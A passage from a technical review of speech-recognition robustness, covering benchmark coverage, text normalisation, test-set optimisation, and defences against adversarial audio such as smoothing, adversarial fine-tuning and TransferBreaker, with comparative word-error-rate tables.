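| HuBERT XL | 8.4% | 15.5 | 20.8 | 26.4 | 38.9 | 69.5 | 33.5 |
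| wav2vec 2.0 large, self-trained | 7.7% | 13.1 | 20.3 | 26.3 | 41.0 | 69.5 | 33.5 |
| Whisper base | 9.6% | 8.7 | 22.5 | 17.9 | 30.1 | 63.9 | 33.6 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 9.7% | 19.0 | 24.1 | 37.3 | 60.6 | 77.3 | 42.4 |

More than half of the gap between Canary and Whisper large-v2 comes from two categories, special effects and room acoustics. Within them, Canary was especially sensitive to echo, the acoustics of real rooms, and changes of speed and pitch. The leaderboard's average does not reflect this weakness because its test sets contain few such conditions. The parliamentary speeches are not sped up, and the meetings in ESB's collection were recorded with headset microphones, which pick up little echo. If a dataset did contain strong echo, its WER alone would not show whether the echo, the accents or the vocabulary caused the errors.

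Canary can still be a reasonable choice for ordinary use despite placing fifth. Excluding special effects and room acoustics would move it up to fourth and narrow its gap to Whisper from 4.5 points to 2.5. Its clean WER was two points lower than Whisper's, so it probably still made fewer total errors in natural noise, where the two degraded by similar amounts. A buyer transcribing headset calls could reasonably follow the leaderboard, while someone building a living-room speaker has more reason to look at the room acoustics column.

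### CHiME and the reverberation benchmarks

The CHiME research challenges use speech recorded in real noise. For CHiME-4, people read sentences from the Wall Street Journal in noisy places into a tablet with six microphones. The best of Gandhi and colleagues' baselines had a WER of 12.7% on CHiME-4, but another, a wav2vec 2.0 encoder-decoder, had 56.9%, probably because the 18 hours of training speech were too few for it. CHiME-6 contains dinner parties recorded, like the AMI meetings, by both near and distant microphones. Shah and colleagues' quality programs give even the near recordings a damage score of 78.1, and the distant ones 100.1, about the same as white noise at 0 dB. Their CHiME-6 test set has only eight speakers.

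*Whisper-RIR-Mega* (Goswami, 2026) pairs 1,600 LibriSpeech recordings with copies that contain room echo. With echo, the reported word error rate (WER) rises by 15.5 points for Whisper tiny and 2.3 points for Whisper large-v3. The reported rates are probably not WERs, because they are 29 to 55% on the clean audiobook recordings, where only 2 to 4% of characters are wrong. Each rate is also a whole number divided by 1,600, which suggests that it is the share of recordings with at least one error. Character error rate rises least for Whisper medium, by 0.5 points, compared with 1.4 points for large-v3, so the conclusion that larger models are always more robust depends on the measure.

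A newer leaderboard for distant speech, Treble Technologies' *FFASR*, runs submitted models on a hidden test set. Online notes titled *FFASR Leaderboard* list nine conditions, including speech without echo and distant speech at several SNR ranges. According to the notes, WER on distant speech at low SNR is several times the WER on the same speech recorded close up.

### Coverage and gaps

| Benchmark | What varies | Clean pairs | Gain change | Adversarial noise | Domain shift |
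|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESB | Style, topic, microphone, transcription convention | No | Not controlled | No | Yes, with training data from each domain |
| Open ASR Leaderboard | As ESB, plus length and language | No | Not controlled | No | Yes |
| Speech Robust Bench | 114 disturbances, plus accents and social gatherings | For artificial disturbances | +20 to +32 dB, with clipping | Yes | In part |
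| CHiME-4 and CHiME-6 | Real noise, distance, style | Near and distant pairs in CHiME-6 | Not controlled | No | Yes |
| Whisper-RIR-Mega | Room echo | Yes | No | No | No |
| FFASR | Distance and noise | Yes | None described | No | No |
| WildASR | Environment, speaker, language | For the environment | No | No | Yes |

Only Speech Robust Bench tests gain, and its mildest level multiplies every sample by ten. None of the benchmarks tests quieter speech or volume changes of a few decibels, like those between microphone settings. The Moonshine researchers tested a range of such changes, but only on two models and one dataset, so developers who want to know how a particular recogniser handles quiet recordings have to test it themselves.

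Adversarial noise also appears in only one benchmark, and there only for English and Spanish. One practical obstacle is that an attacker fits the perturbation to the model, so benchmark organisers have to run a new attack on every model. They can't hand out a fixed set of attacked recordings, as they can with traffic noise.

The controlled tests also mostly apply one disturbance at a time, which makes the cause of an error identifiable. But a real recording may be quiet, noisy and full of echo at once, and the combined effect can be larger than the sum of the separate ones. All of these benchmarks rank finished models, so they can't show whether a change meant to improve robustness made recognition of clean speech worse.

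### Text normalisation

The rules for cleaning up text before scoring can decide which model comes first. On ESB, with punctuation and capitals counted, the fine-tuned Whisper had a word error rate of 10.6%, against 11.0% for the transducer. When Gandhi and colleagues applied Whisper's text normaliser to the same outputs, the transducer came first, with 7.2% against 7.4%. Which ranking is relevant depends on whether the user needs a finished document or only the words.

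In some languages, the normaliser distorts the score. Manohar, Pillai and Sherly (2024), in *What is lost in Normalization?*, tested the version of Whisper's normaliser for languages other than English. It replaces a class of Unicode characters called marks with spaces. In Hindi, Tamil and Malayalam, this class includes vowel signs, so the normaliser deletes them and breaks words into fragments. A wrong vowel sign then no longer counts as an error. If a word breaks into four fragments and one is wrong, the error rate for that word is 25% instead of 100%.

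For Whisper small, normalisation lowered WER by 5.1 points in English and by 152.2 points in Malayalam, where it started at 287.4%. In versions fine-tuned on each language, normalisation still reduced WER by 10.7 points in Hindi and 34.1 in Malayalam. According to Manohar and colleagues, the developers of several later models, including Meta's MMS, adopted the same routine, so published WERs for these languages may be far too low.

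### Test sets that models have learned

The test sets of the Open ASR Leaderboard are public, and Srivastav and colleagues say they cannot rule out that a model has trained on them. Even without the test recordings, a model can learn a dataset's peculiarities from its official training set. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026) calls this benchmark optimisation, meaning that a score improves because the model has fitted arbitrary features of the test data rather than because it recognises speech better.

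*Measuring benchmark optimization in speech recognition*, by Lebryk, Bezzam and Baird, looks for such optimization in 11 open models, starting with errors in the reference transcripts of VoxPopuli. In one recording, the speaker says "Thank you, Mr President", but the reference omits the thanks. Six models omitted them too, including four of the leaderboard's top ten from March 2026. When the researchers generated the same sentence with the cloned voice of a parliamentary speaker recorded after the models' training, only one model omitted the thanks, and with a generic synthetic voice none did. So the models can recognise these words, but something in the sound of the original recording leads six of them to follow the dataset's transcription style instead.

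In a second test, the researchers silenced numbers in the recordings. Some of the strongest models still produced the correct number in 30 to 40% of LibriSpeech examples, and several did so less often on newly collected recordings. A third test used words that the datasets spell differently but that sound the same, such as "Mr" in VoxPopuli and "Mister" in LibriSpeech. A model that chose at random would match each dataset's spelling half the time, but some models matched it about 90% of the time.

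None of this proves that developers trained on the test sets, since the official training sets have the same spellings and probably similar errors. But reproducing them does affect the scores. Lebryk and colleagues found likely reference errors in about 3% of the words in VoxPopuli, and *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026) concludes that any model with a WER below 3% there must be reproducing some of them. The optimised models reproduced 18 to 30% of the wrong references. If the reproduced errors are about as long as the others, this lowers the models' WER on VoxPopuli by 0.5 to 0.9 points and their leaderboard average by about 0.1 points. In March 2026, only 0.05 points separated the top two models.

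Private test sets only partly solve the problem. Hugging Face asked the two data companies not to sell the test recordings to their clients, but a developer who buys similar recordings from the same company may still gain an advantage. This is one reason the leaderboard uses two suppliers and weights them equally.

### Small differences

A test set is a sample, so another set of recordings from the same source would give a slightly different WER. In his earlier study, Goswami computed a 95% confidence interval of 4.69 to 5.78% for Whisper small on 1,500 clean LibriSpeech recordings. A half-point gap between two models tested on different samples of this size could easily be due to chance.

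Testing both conditions on the same recordings makes the comparison more precise, because a sentence's difficulty affects both scores and cancels out when they are subtracted. Room echo raised Whisper small's WER by 2.50 points (interval 2.06 to 2.98). With separate samples of clean and echoing recordings, the interval would have been nearly twice as wide, and getting it back to this width would have taken more than three times as many recordings. The models on the leaderboard are also tested on the same recordings as each other, but Srivastav and colleagues report the averages without intervals, so readers can't tell which of the small gaps between the top models are real.

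Intervals of this kind can still be too narrow if they assume that every recording is independent. The TED test set in Speech Robust Bench has 1,155 recordings but only 16 speakers. If a model happens to have trouble with two of those speakers, the same problem will affect many recordings.

### Extreme values and repeated output

One very hard dataset can determine an average. In Speech Robust Bench's Spanish tests, Canary 1B ranks last of six models, with an average of 120.3, because it scores 700 on accented speech. Without that category, it ranks second, with an average of 23.7. A reader who saw only the overall average might think Canary is bad at Spanish in general, rather than at accented Spanish in particular. Similarly, on the *Open Danish ASR Leaderboard* in June 2026, Whisper base had an average WER of 122% over five test sets, but its WER was 276% on one of them and averaged 84%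 over the other four.

In Whisper, a common cause of WERs this high is looping, in which the decoder keeps repeating a phrase. In *Too Good to Be True* (de Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann, 2026), a study of recordings cleaned up by noise-removal software, the worst loop produced a WER of 2,161%. In a test set of 676 recordings, the size of the study's larger one, a single failure like that adds 3.2 percentage points to the average WER per recording, which is more than many of the differences between models reported on benchmarks.

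De Oliveira and colleagues also asked 20 people to transcribe some of the recordings and compared their accuracy with that of the recognisers. Across the clean, noisy and processed versions, the correlation between the listeners' accuracy and that of an English-only Whisper base model was 0.50. Capping each WER at 100% raised the correlation to 0.99.

Capping each recording's word error rate at 100% makes averages more stable, but it hides how much text a model invents. An empty transcript and one with twenty invented words for every spoken word both score 100%, although a user would much rather have the empty one. A benchmark can avoid this by also reporting the number of recordings on which the model looped.

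## Does making a recogniser robust to attack cost accuracy on clean speech?

Making a recogniser robust to attack usually reduces its accuracy on clean speech, but the size of the drop depends heavily on the method. Most of the defences below raise clean WER by one to five points and lower WER under attack by tens of points. Research on classification shows that a drop in clean accuracy can be unavoidable, but only under assumptions that speech may not meet. In the most detailed recent experiments on speech, training against a different attack roughly halved the drop but left the recogniser weaker against attackers who know its weights.

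### One reliable feature and many weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that accuracy and robustness conflict in a simple classification problem. In a version of that problem with invented numbers, a classifier must choose between two labels, +1 and −1, using one reliable feature and 10,000 weak ones. The reliable feature equals the correct label 95% of the time. Each weak feature is 0.03 times the correct label plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

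A single weak feature gives the right answer only 51% of the time, but the sign of the average of all 10,000 is correct 99.9% of the time, because the noise in the average has a standard deviation of only 0.01. A classifier trained only for accuracy will therefore rely on the weak features.

Now an attacker can change every feature by up to 0.06. When the label is +1, the attacker can move the mean of each weak feature from 0.03 to −0.03, so their average nearly always indicates the wrong label. The reliable feature moves from 1 to 0.94 at worst, so its sign stays the same.

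| Feature used | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the weak features | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Reliable feature | 95.0% | 95.0% |

Combining the features does not remove the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness. When the reliable feature and the weak average disagree on clean data, the weak average is nearly always right. Under attack they disagree 95% of the time, and the reliable feature is right when they do. The classifier cannot distinguish the two cases, so it loses either about five percentage points of clean accuracy or nearly all of its accuracy under attack.

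The conflict is a property of the data distribution, so more training data would not help. *Decoder-free Robustness Disentanglement without (Additional) Supervision* (2020) gives a variation in which the best possible classifier is 94.4% accurate on clean data, while a robust one is 88.0% accurate with or without an attack.

### Clean error and boundary error

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split a classifier's error under attack into two parts:

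robust error = clean error + boundary error

Clean error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong without an attack. Boundary error is the share it gets right but that a perturbation within the budget can push across the decision boundary. In the example, the weak average has a clean error of 0.1% and a boundary error of 99.7%. The reliable feature has a clean error of 5% and no boundary error.

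Their training method, TRADES, gives each part its own term in the loss:

loss = L(f(x), y) + β · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of D( f(x), f(x + δ) )

L is the ordinary loss on the clean input, and D measures how much an attacker can change the classifier's output, whether or not that output was correct. The constant β reflects how much clean accuracy the developer is willing to give up for stability.

### Is the cost unavoidable?

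*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) proves that a classifier can be both accurate and robust if the classes are far enough apart. If examples of different classes are always at least 2r apart, an example that an attacker moves by less than r is still closer to its own class than to any other. A classifier that chooses the nearest class is then correct on every example, attacked or not. The theorem does not apply to the example above, because the classes there overlap.

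Speech under a faint attack may be closer to the separated case. The intelligibility score of 0.97 mentioned earlier suggests that listeners can still understand recordings attacked at an SNR of 27 dB, so the information needed for a correct transcript is probably still there. Any loss of clean accuracy would then come from limited training data or from the training method. But the theorem shows only that a suitable classifier exists, not that training will find it from a few hundred hours of speech.

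If the problem is too little transcribed speech, untranscribed recordings might help. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) describes robust self-training, in which an ordinary model labels unlabelled inputs. A new model then trains on these and the original labelled data, with and without attacks. The stability term in TRADES needs no correct labels, so it suits this method.

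*Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) attributes the trade-off to shortcuts, which are correlations that hold only in the training environment. One example is the high-frequency cues that audiobooks have and phone calls lack. A model that ignores shortcuts loses accuracy in the training environment but gains it elsewhere. This explanation fits domain shift better than attacks, because an attacker can also disturb features that are useful in every environment.

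For images, the gap between standard and robust models remains wide in practice. Nafez and colleagues cite a clean accuracy of 87.8% for the best standard models on ImageNet, a large set of photographs. The best robust models reach 77.0% on clean images and 57.7% under attack.

### From one label to a transcript

A recogniser outputs a sequence of words, so its transcript of a recording can be partly right. We therefore replace boundary error with WER degradation, the increase in word error rate under attack. Under a true worst-case attack, this cannot be negative, because the attacker can leave the recording unchanged. Unlike boundary error, it does not measure the share of recordings near a boundary. It can exceed 100 points, because one transcript may lose a single word while another gains hundreds.

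A single perturbation can also target every word in the recording. If each word independently had a 99% chance of still being transcribed correctly under attack, a 20-word sentence would be fully correct only 82% of the time. The theory therefore gives a reason to expect that robustness lowers accuracy on clean speech, but it cannot predict how much WER would rise.

### Differences between models and changes to one model

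Shah and colleagues plotted clean WER against degradation for the models in Speech Robust Bench. More accurate models tended to be more robust, although the relationship was much weaker for adversarial attacks than for other disturbances. Whether a defence makes a given recogniser less accurate is a separate question.

For attacks, the relationship also depends on which models are included. Among the nine English models in their main comparison, which leaves out small and less accurate ones, clean WER has a correlation of 0.75 with the normalised degradation under non-adversarial disturbances. Its correlation with the degradation under per-recording attacks is −0.28, meaning that the more accurate models were slightly less robust to these attacks. Excluding Whisper base changes this second correlation to −0.90. These figures are rough because there are so few models, but they do not suggest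 that a more accurate recogniser will resist attacks better.

*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compares 18 image classifiers and finds that more accurate ones fail under smaller perturbations. According to its fitted formula, the max-norm perturbation needed to fool a classifier with 80% accuracy is about a third of that needed for one with 60%.

Across different models, accuracy on clean speech and robustness to attack can rise together even if adding a defence to any one model lowers its clean accuracy. Suppose a small recogniser has a WER of 10% on clean speech and 60% under attack, and a larger one trained on more data has 5% and 45%. Adding a defence to the larger one might change its WERs to 7% and 25%, making it two points worse on clean speech. Increasing model size and training data can improve both figures, but a defence usually leaves size and data unchanged and gives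 the same network a harder task. Only experiments that compare a model with and without a defence can measure the resulting loss of clean accuracy.

### Removing fast-changing sound

Adversarial perturbations often contain a lot of high-frequency sound, so one simple defence is to filter it out. Pizarro, Kolossa and Fischer (2021), in *Robustifying automatic speech recognition by extracting slowly varying features*, tested a low-pass filter that removes frequencies above about 7 kHz. They also tested slow feature analysis, which works in four steps:

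1. Take each pair of neighbouring samples, x₀ and x₁, and add their squares and product as new features.
2. Rescale and decorrelate the features.
3. Find the combination of features that changes least from one moment to the next.
4. Give the recogniser this combination instead of the original waveform.

Their hybrid recogniser used a small neural network to classify short stretches of sound and a hidden Markov model to assemble them into words. It only had to recognise spoken digits. The attacks were targeted, so the researchers measured WER against the attacker's chosen digits, and a higher value means a less successful attack. The table gives averages over five training runs.

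| Processing | Clean WER | WER against the attacker's target |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79% | 10.46% |
| Low-pass filter | 0.80% | 44.32% |
| Slow features | 2.28% | 43.50% |
| Both | 2.21% | 94.14% |

The low-pass filter barely reduced accuracy on clean speech, while using both methods nearly tripled the word error rate (WER) on clean speech. Training on processed speech was not enough without the same processing at test time, because the recogniser's output then had a WER of only 10 to 13% against the attacker's target text.

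Blocking the attacker's target does not restore the correct transcript, however. In one example the speaker said "five seven" and the attacker wanted "eight six five". With either method, the recogniser returned "five five".

Pizarro and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test an adaptive attack, meaning one that takes the defence into account. An attacker who knew about the filter could keep the perturbation below 7 kHz. The small loss of accuracy on clean speech may also be specific to digits, since a recogniser with a large vocabulary has many more similar words to distinguish.

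### Adding noise and taking a vote

Olivier and Raj (2021) tested adaptive attacks in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*. Randomised smoothing adds random noise to every recording before recognition. If the noise is much larger than the attacker's perturbation, the noisy versions of the clean and attacked recordings are almost indistinguishable, so the recogniser should treat them alike.

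The difficulty is recognising the noisy speech. On LibriSpeech, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 raised the word error rate of DeepSpeech2, a CTC model, from 9.7% to 63%. Fine-tuning the model for one epoch on speech with the same noise lowered the error rate to 16%.

They then ran the recogniser on 16 differently noisy copies of each recording and combined the transcripts with ROVER, an older method that aligns the transcripts and picks the most common word at each position. This lowered the WER to 12%. Choosing the most common whole transcript does not work, because 100 noisy copies typically give 100 different transcripts.

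| DeepSpeech2 | WER without attack, full test set | WER without attack, 100 recordings | SNR needed for a targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 9.7% | 8% | 27 dB |
| Fine-tuned, σ = 0.01 | 9% | 11% | 14 dB |
| Fine-tuned, σ = 0.02 | 12% | 14% | 8 dB |

The stronger defence raises WER on clean speech by 2.3 points on the full test set and by 6 points on the first 100 recordings, which were used for the attacks. The full-set estimate is more reliable. The weaker defence had a slightly lower WER than the original model on the full set, perhaps because of the extra training and the vote.

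Olivier and Raj attacked these models using gradients averaged over 16 noisy copies, so that the random noise did not hide the direction of attack. The targeted attack still succeeded, but against the stronger defence its perturbation had to be about nine times larger in amplitude and was clearly audible. Under untargeted attacks at an SNR of at least 20 dB, the defences lowered WER by 20 to 50 points.

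Smoothing can also provide a mathematical guarantee. Suppose that the noisy recogniser stays within a given WER of some sentence with probability p, where p is above one half. Then for any perturbation with an L2 norm below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

it still stays within that WER more than half the time. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. With σ = 0.02 and p = 0.9, R is 0.026. A ten-second recording with an RMS amplitude of 0.04 has a norm of 16, so the guarantee covers only perturbations at an SNR above 56 dB. Perturbations at 27 dB are about 28 times too large for it. Computing the guarantee would also take thousands of runs of the recogniser per recording, so the evidence for this defence comes from the attacks that it withstood.

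The defence is sensitive to volume because it adds noise at a fixed level, σ. Noise with σ = 0.01 gave most recordings an SNR of 10 to 14 dB. If a recording were 20 dB quieter, the same noise would be louder than the speech, at an SNR of −10 to −6 dB. Software would have to normalise the volume before adding the noise.

### Early adversarial training for speech

Adversarial training adds attacks to the training data. The first experiments with it aimed to make recognisers robust to ordinary noise. *Training Augmentation with Adversarial Examples for Robust Speech Recognition* (Sun, Yeh and colleagues, 2018) computed each attack with a single gradient step and tested on Aurora-4, a benchmark of noisy read speech. Word error rate fell from 18.11% to 14.75% on speech with both noise and microphone distortion, but rose from 3.21% to 3.51% on clean speech.

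Later work used stronger attacks. Joshi, Kataria and colleagues (2022), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Hybrid Speech Recognition*, jointly fine-tuned a recogniser and a denoiser (a network that removes noise from its input) on adversarial examples. Under PGD with 500 steps, WER against the correct transcript fell by 45.08 points on average, while clean WER rose by 1.17 points. Huq, Zhang and Hu (2023), in *MIXPGD*, combined adversarial examples computed with and without the correct transcripts. They report a 4.1% improvement in WER over earlier defences under white-box attack.

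Other researchers left the recogniser unchanged and cleaned its input. In *Mel Frequency Spectral Domain Defenses against Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems* (2022), a network called WaveGAN regenerates each recording before recognition. On 100 LibriSpeech recordings, this raised WER on clean speech from 12.7% to 17.6% but lowered it under attack. WER fell from 113.5% to 41.7% for attacks with a max-norm budget of 0.01, and from 58.5% to 26.2% for those with the smallest L2 budget.

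### Attacks that survive fine-tuning

TransferBreaker is a defence for the common situation in which an organisation fine-tunes a public recogniser such as Whisper on private recordings and deploys it without releasing the new weights. An attacker without those weights can still compute perturbations on the public model.

Nafez and colleagues fine-tuned the four multilingual models described earlier on about 30 hours each of Polish, Portuguese and Arabic. Averaged over the 12 combinations of model and language, fine-tuning lowered clean WER from 24.5% to 16.4%. The attacker computed perturbations on the public models, at an SNR of at least 27 dB, without querying the private fine-tuned models. These perturbations raised the fine-tuned models' WER to 92.6%.

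More fine-tuning data hardly improved robustness. The researchers fine-tuned two of the models on 1,000 hours of Polish parliamentary speech. Clean WER kept improving, but between 30 and 1,000 hours the WER under attack fell by only four to five points and stayed at about 82%. This is plausibly because fine-tuning changes the public weights only slightly, so a direction that disrupts the public model also disrupts the private one.

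### The three components of TransferBreaker

Standard adversarial fine-tuning attacks the model being trained and adds the resulting examples to its training data. For a small budget ε, this approximately minimises

L_t + ε · ‖∇L_t‖₁

where L_t is the loss of the private model and the norm adds up the absolute gradient over all samples. To make this small, the model has to become insensitive to changes in every direction, which is a demanding goal.

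Base adversarial fine-tuning, the first component of TransferBreaker, computes the perturbations on the public model instead, whose weights do not change. The approximate objective becomes

L_t + ε · ∇L_t · u_b

where u_b is the direction that most increases the public model's loss. The private model now only has to resist a perturbation in this direction, which is the one that an attacker without the private weights would choose. Nafez and colleagues argue that this leaves the model freer to fit the clean speech.

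Latent Jacobian regularisation acts on the encoder. It penalises the distance between the private encoder's vectors for the attacked recording and the public encoder's vectors for the clean one:

(1/d) · ‖h_t(x + δ) − h_b(x)‖²

Here h_t and h_b are the outputs of the private and public encoders, and d is the number of values compared. The public encoder stays fixed during training and serves as a reference. If both outputs came from the private encoder and training could change both, training could reduce the distance to zero by making the encoder produce the same output for every recording.

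HybridGrad, the remaining component, prepares the model for attackers who train a copy of it. At first, the perturbation follows the public model's gradient almost entirely. The weight on the private model's gradient then increases until the two are weighted equally. This favours perturbations that work on both models, which are also likely to work on a copy.

For each training example, the software randomly selects either a perturbation from the public model or a hybrid one. The total loss is the sum of the loss on clean speech, four times the loss on attacked speech and 2.5 times the encoder penalty. Training uses an SNR limit of 22 dB, so the perturbations are louder than those in the tests.

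### Results against the public-model attack

The averages below cover all four models and three languages.

| Training | Clean WER | WER under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 16.4% | 92.6% |
| Standard adversarial fine-tuning | 20.3% | 42.8% |
| TransferBreaker | 18.9% | 27.8% |

TransferBreaker lowers WER under attack by 64.8 points but raises WER on clean speech by 2.5 points, losing almost a third of what fine-tuning gained there. Clean WER rose from 12.6% to 12.7% for Whisper large-v3-turbo in Portuguese, but from 12.2% to 16.8% for wav2vec 2.0 in Polish.

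The figure of 27.8% is slightly optimistic because stronger attacks exist. One of them also applies random changes, such as shifts and filters, at each step, and it raised WER in Polish and Portuguese by about two points more than the standard test attack did. Nafez and colleagues report no error bars, citing the cost of repeated training, so differences of a point or less could be due to chance.

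Base adversarial fine-tuning does well without the other two components. It averages 18.9% error on clean speech and 27.3% under attack on the nine combinations for which Nafez and colleagues report it, compared with 19.6% and 28.4% for the complete method. The other two components help mainly against better-informed attackers.

The robustness partly extends to ordinary noise. In the babble test mentioned earlier, WER rose by 1.2 to 3.9 points for the defended Polish models, compared with 3.3 to 10.4 for the undefended ones. Defended Whisper medium still had a slightly higher WER in the noise than its undefended version, 13.2% against 12.9%, because its clean WER was higher.

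These experiments also suggest that some of the loss in clean accuracy is avoidable. On the same nine combinations, standard adversarial fine-tuning raised clean WER by 4.6 points and the public-model version raised it by 2.3 points, so the choice of training attack accounts for about half the loss. Doubling the standard method's training from four epochs to eight lowered Whisper medium's clean WER in Polish from 12.9% to 12.5% and its WER under attack from 44.0% to 41.5%. Since both improved, accuracy and robustness do not trade off at a fixed rate.

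Limited transcribed speech is less well supported as the cause. With about two and a half hours each of Finnish and Vietnamese, TransferBreaker raised the clean WER of Whisper medium by 1.8 and 1.4 points. With 30 hours of the other languages, it raised it by 1.5 to 2.6 points. This is weak evidence because the languages differ, but the increase did not shrink with more data.

Putting more weight on attacked speech reduces errors under attack only up to a point. Nafez and colleagues varied that weight for Whisper medium in Polish. Raising it from 2 to 4 increased clean WER from 11.5% to 12.0% and lowered WER under attack from 25.9% to 24.2%. Raising it further to 6 increased both, to 13.2% and 24.8%.

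### Attackers who know the defence

An attacker who knows how TransferBreaker works can apply it to other recordings and attack the resulting copy. Nafez and colleagues did this with audiobooks, and then with the data they had used for the private model. They also attacked the private model directly. The table gives the WER of models defended by TransferBreaker.

| What the attacker has | Whisper medium, Polish | wav2vec 2.0, Polish | Whisper medium, Portuguese | wav2vec 2.0, Portuguese |
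|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | 24.2% | 24.8% | 21.7% | 32.7% |
| Public model and defence method | 44.1% | 40.7% | 44.7% | 48.9% |
| Public model, defence method and private data | 48.6% | 45.2% | 49.1% | 53.4% |
| Weights of the private model | 57.5% | 54.5% | 58.3% | 61.0% |

An attacker who knows only the method can raise WER above 40% in all four cases. Computing the perturbation on six stages of the copy's training adds another two to three points in Polish.

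Against such attackers, TransferBreaker's advantage over standard adversarial fine-tuning nearly disappears. When the attacker trains a copy on audiobooks, the two methods average 43.1% and 45.0% across Polish and Portuguese. When the attacker has the private weights, they are within 0.6 points. Base adversarial fine-tuning alone is clearly worse in both situations, at 56.7% with a copy and 62 to 70% with the weights. So although it loses little accuracy on clean speech, it protects against a narrower group of attackers. That is a reasonable choice if the organisation can keep its training method secret, but security engineers generally avoid relying on such secrecy.

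### Clean cost per point of robustness

Dividing the rise in clean WER by the fall in WER under attack gives the clean accuracy lost for each point of robustness gained. These ratios can be compared fairly only if the model, recordings and attack are the same. Nafez and colleagues meet these conditions in tests of Whisper medium, using an attack generated from the public model. The table averages their results for Polish and Portuguese. It includes two defences that clean the audio: CleanUNet, an ordinary denoiser, and a purifier based on a diffusion model, which generates data by gradually removing noise.

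| Defence | Clean WER | WER under attack | Clean cost per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.1% | 85.2% | – |
| CleanUNet | 12.6% | 63.4% | 0.07 |
| Diffusion purifier | 26.3% | 53.1% | 0.47 |
| Standard adversarial fine-tuning | 14.5% | 43.5% | 0.08 |
| Base adversarial fine-tuning | 12.6% | 21.0% | 0.02 |
| TransferBreaker | 13.6% | 23.0% | 0.04 |

CleanUNet loses a moderate amount of clean accuracy for each point gained under attack, but only because its total loss on clean speech is small. WER under attack remains above 60%, so the ratio should be read alongside the final error rate.

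Across studies, the attacks differ too much for a ranking. The next table shows the range.

| Defence | Rise in clean WER | Fall in attacked WER | Clean cost per point | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint fine-tuning with a denoiser | 1.17 | 45.08 | 0.03 | PGD, 500 steps |
| WaveGAN | 4.9 | 71.8 | 0.07 | PGD, max-norm 0.01 |
| WaveGAN | 4.9 | 32.3 | 0.15 | PGD, L2 norm 0.5 |
| Smoothing, σ = 0.02 | 2.3 to 6 | 20 to 50 | 0.05 to 0.30 | Adaptive PGD, SNR of 20 dB or more |
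| Standard adversarial fine-tuning | 3.9 | 49.8 | 0.08 | From the public model, 27 dB |
| TransferBreaker | 2.5 | 64.8 | 0.04 | From the public model, 27 dB |

WaveGAN lowers clean accuracy by the same amount whatever the size of the attack, but relative to the errors it prevents, that loss is twice as large under the smaller attack, which causes less damage in the first place. This comparison omits Pizarro and colleagues' filters because WER against an attacker's target does not measure how much of the correct transcript survived.

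The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the attack budget. For TransferBreaker's four white-box tests, the undefended models' WER under the same attack is unknown, but it should be at least as high as under the attack from the public model. If so, the defence loses at most about 0.10 points of clean accuracy for each point gained under attack, more than double the figure in the table.

The methods also need different amounts of computation. Training Whisper medium with TransferBreaker takes about 12 times as long per epoch as ordinary fine-tuning, but the finished model runs at normal speed. Smoothing needs little extra training but runs the recogniser 16 times on every recording.

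The ratio also determines how common attacks must be before a defence reduces total errors. TransferBreaker raises WER by 2.5 points on clean recordings and lowers it by 64.8 on attacked ones, so the average WER falls only if more than about one recording in 27 is attacked. For standard adversarial fine-tuning, the threshold is about one in 14. Few dictation services are likely to face attacks that often. A content moderation system may still need the defence at much lower rates, because the recordings an attacker alters are the ones it most needs to transcribe correctly.

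## Can adversarial training help on new domains without that cost?

Adversarial training may help on new domains without reducing clean accuracy, but the measured gain is small and comes mainly from one experiment. Qi and colleagues' method, WAPAT, adds adversarial perturbations to a recogniser's internal representation of speech instead of to the sound. They report that it lowered the average WER on eight unfamiliar test sets from 36.47% to 32.58%, while clean WER hardly changed. But the averages they published for four rival methods do not match the individual results, and most of WAPAT's advantage over ordinary adversarial training comes from one noisy test set. Later training methods that reward consistent output lower clean WER more clearly, but their main tests do not include new domains.

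### Perturbing a representation instead of the sound

A perturbation computed on the waveform usually sounds like hiss, which no accent or speaking style would produce, so training on it may teach the model little about real speech. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) makes this argument for images. It treats realistic images as a thin surface, or manifold, in the space of all possible pixel values. Ordinary adversarial examples lie off this surface, but an attacker can also find some on it. Models that are more robust to the examples on the surface also tend to be more accurate on new images.

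Adversarial training often improves language models. *FreeLB* (2019) perturbs word embeddings, the vectors that represent words in a model, and reports better results on several tests of language understanding. For image classifiers, it cites accuracy drops of up to 10% on one dataset and 15% on another.

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Enhance the Visual Representation via Discrete Adversarial Training*, suggest that the difference arises because text consists of discrete symbols, so an altered word resembles a typing error a person could make, whereas altered pixels don't resemble anything found in the world. They therefore used a network called VQGAN, which replaces each patch of an image with the nearest entry in a learned list of "visual words" and rebuilds the picture. Their method computes a perturbation, adds it to the image and passes the result through VQGAN again, so the training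 example also consists of visual words. This raised the accuracy of ResNet50, a standard classifier, from 76.13% to 76.52% on ordinary photographs and from 24.09% to 27.27% on sketches.

Six of the seven researchers behind WAPAT also worked on that study. WAPAT is more like FreeLB, however, because it adds continuous numbers to internal vectors and never converts the result back into a phoneme or a sound. It is therefore only an assumption that its examples resemble real speech. Mao and colleagues did compare the internal statistics of clean and altered images, and found that the two were closer with their method than with ordinary adversarial training.

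### The recogniser that WAPAT fine-tunes

WAPAT starts from *SpeechLM*, a model that Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022) pre-trained on untranscribed speech and unrelated text. In the base version, the lower six transformer layers (the Speech Transformer) process only speech, and the upper six (the Shared Transformer) process both speech and text. A CTC head produces the transcript.

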